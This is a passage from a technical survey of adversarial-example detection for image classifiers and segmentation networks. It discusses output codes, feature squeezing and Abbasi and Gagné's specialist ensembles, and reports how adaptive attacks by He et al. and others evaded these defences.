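Which score worked best also depended on the dataset. The version that counts unusual pixels led on Cityscapes but reached only 54.3% on Pascal VOC, where images contain few objects. On ADE20K, a segmentation dataset with 150 classes, all the detectors performed much closer to random guessing, and the simple uncertainty measures were slightly ahead.

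On clean Cityscapes images, the smaller segmentation network's average overlap between predicted and true regions was 76.5% with the code and 76.4% without it. With the code, this overlap fell by about two points on another set of road scenes and by 2.5 points on ADE20K. For object detection, average precision fell by less than one point on both Pascal VOC and the road scenes.

### An attacker who knows about the detector

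None of the attacks was designed to avoid detection. They used the network's weights to cause wrong predictions, but their loss functions did not include the detector's score. The detection rates therefore apply to an attacker who does not know about the detector or ignores it.

An adaptive attack would be easy to set up because every step of the decoding is differentiable. The attacker could add the inconsistency error to the loss and search for a wrong answer with a small error. Görnhardt and colleagues tried a similar term in training, where it encouraged the network to produce consistent bits. Derivation 17 shows that consistent wrong outputs exist, but not how much the image must change to produce them.

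Feature squeezing failed against attacks designed to evade its detector. He et al. searched for images that the network misclassified in the same way before and after simplification. They succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image they attacked, with an average L2 change of 0.60. The resulting images had a lower average suspicion score than genuine ones, 0.168 compared with 0.225. Performing as well as feature squeezing against attackers who ignore the detector is therefore weak evidence that a defence is secure.

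### Specialists that disagree

An ensemble can also detect attacks if its members recognise different sets of classes. Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, ran FGSM on training images to find the most common wrong answers for each class. For each class, they then trained one specialist on the classes that accounted for at least 80% of those mistakes and another on the remaining classes. Ten classes therefore give 20 specialists, plus one generalist trained on all ten.

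Each specialist learns only from the classes in its own set and chooses among them, whereas every member of an output code learns from all classes. Each class belongs to the sets of ten specialists and the generalist. If all eleven vote for it, the ensemble averages their probabilities. Otherwise, it averages those of all 21 members, and the resulting low confidence serves as a warning.

**Derivation 18.** When the members disagree, no class can have a confidence above 0.5. Only eleven members can give a class any probability, and at most ten of them vote for it. The eleventh prefers another class, so it gives this one at most 0.5. The average is therefore at most 10.5/21 = 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 rejects every disagreement, so an attacker must get all eleven members to agree on the wrong class.

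He and colleagues attacked the MNIST version by adding up the losses of all the members that could output the target class. The attack succeeded on every digit they tried, and all of those members gave the same wrong answer. The average L2 change was 2.50, which was 81% larger than for a single network. By Derivation 3, fooling eleven equally robust members with unrelated gradients would take a change 3.3 times as large as fooling one. The measured factor of 1.8 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.24 between the members' gradients.

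The specialists gave the least protection when the target was a class often confused with the true one under attack, which is the case they were meant to help with most. The average change there was only 1.86. He et al. did not attack the CIFAR-10 version because its low accuracy already led to low confidence on ordinary images.

Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble*, later tested a revised version. The table compares it with one ordinary network and an ensemble of five, with a suitable rejection threshold for each. An attack succeeds only if the model accepts the wrong answer:

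| Result, in per cent | One network | Five networks | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean images misclassified or wrongly rejected | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| MNIST, success of transferred FGSM | 48.2 | 24.0 | 18.6 |
| MNIST, success of ten-step white-box attack | 66.8 | 48.6 | 13.6 |
| CIFAR-10, clean images misclassified or wrongly rejected | 12.1 | 18.5 | 21.3 |
| CIFAR-10, success of transferred FGSM | 59.4 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
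| CIFAR-10, success of ten-step white-box attack | 93.9 | 45.8 | 34.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the specialists let fewer attacks through but made more errors on clean images. The white-box attack followed the gradient of the ensemble's averaged output. Unlike He and colleagues' attack, it did not directly optimise for agreement among the eleven relevant members.

Abbasi and colleagues responded to that attack by testing a weaker attacker, who knew the defence but not its weights. This attacker built targeted adversarial digits using a separately trained ensemble of specialists. The original ensemble rejected 74 of 100 digits. Some of the 26 it accepted had changed enough to mislead a person too.
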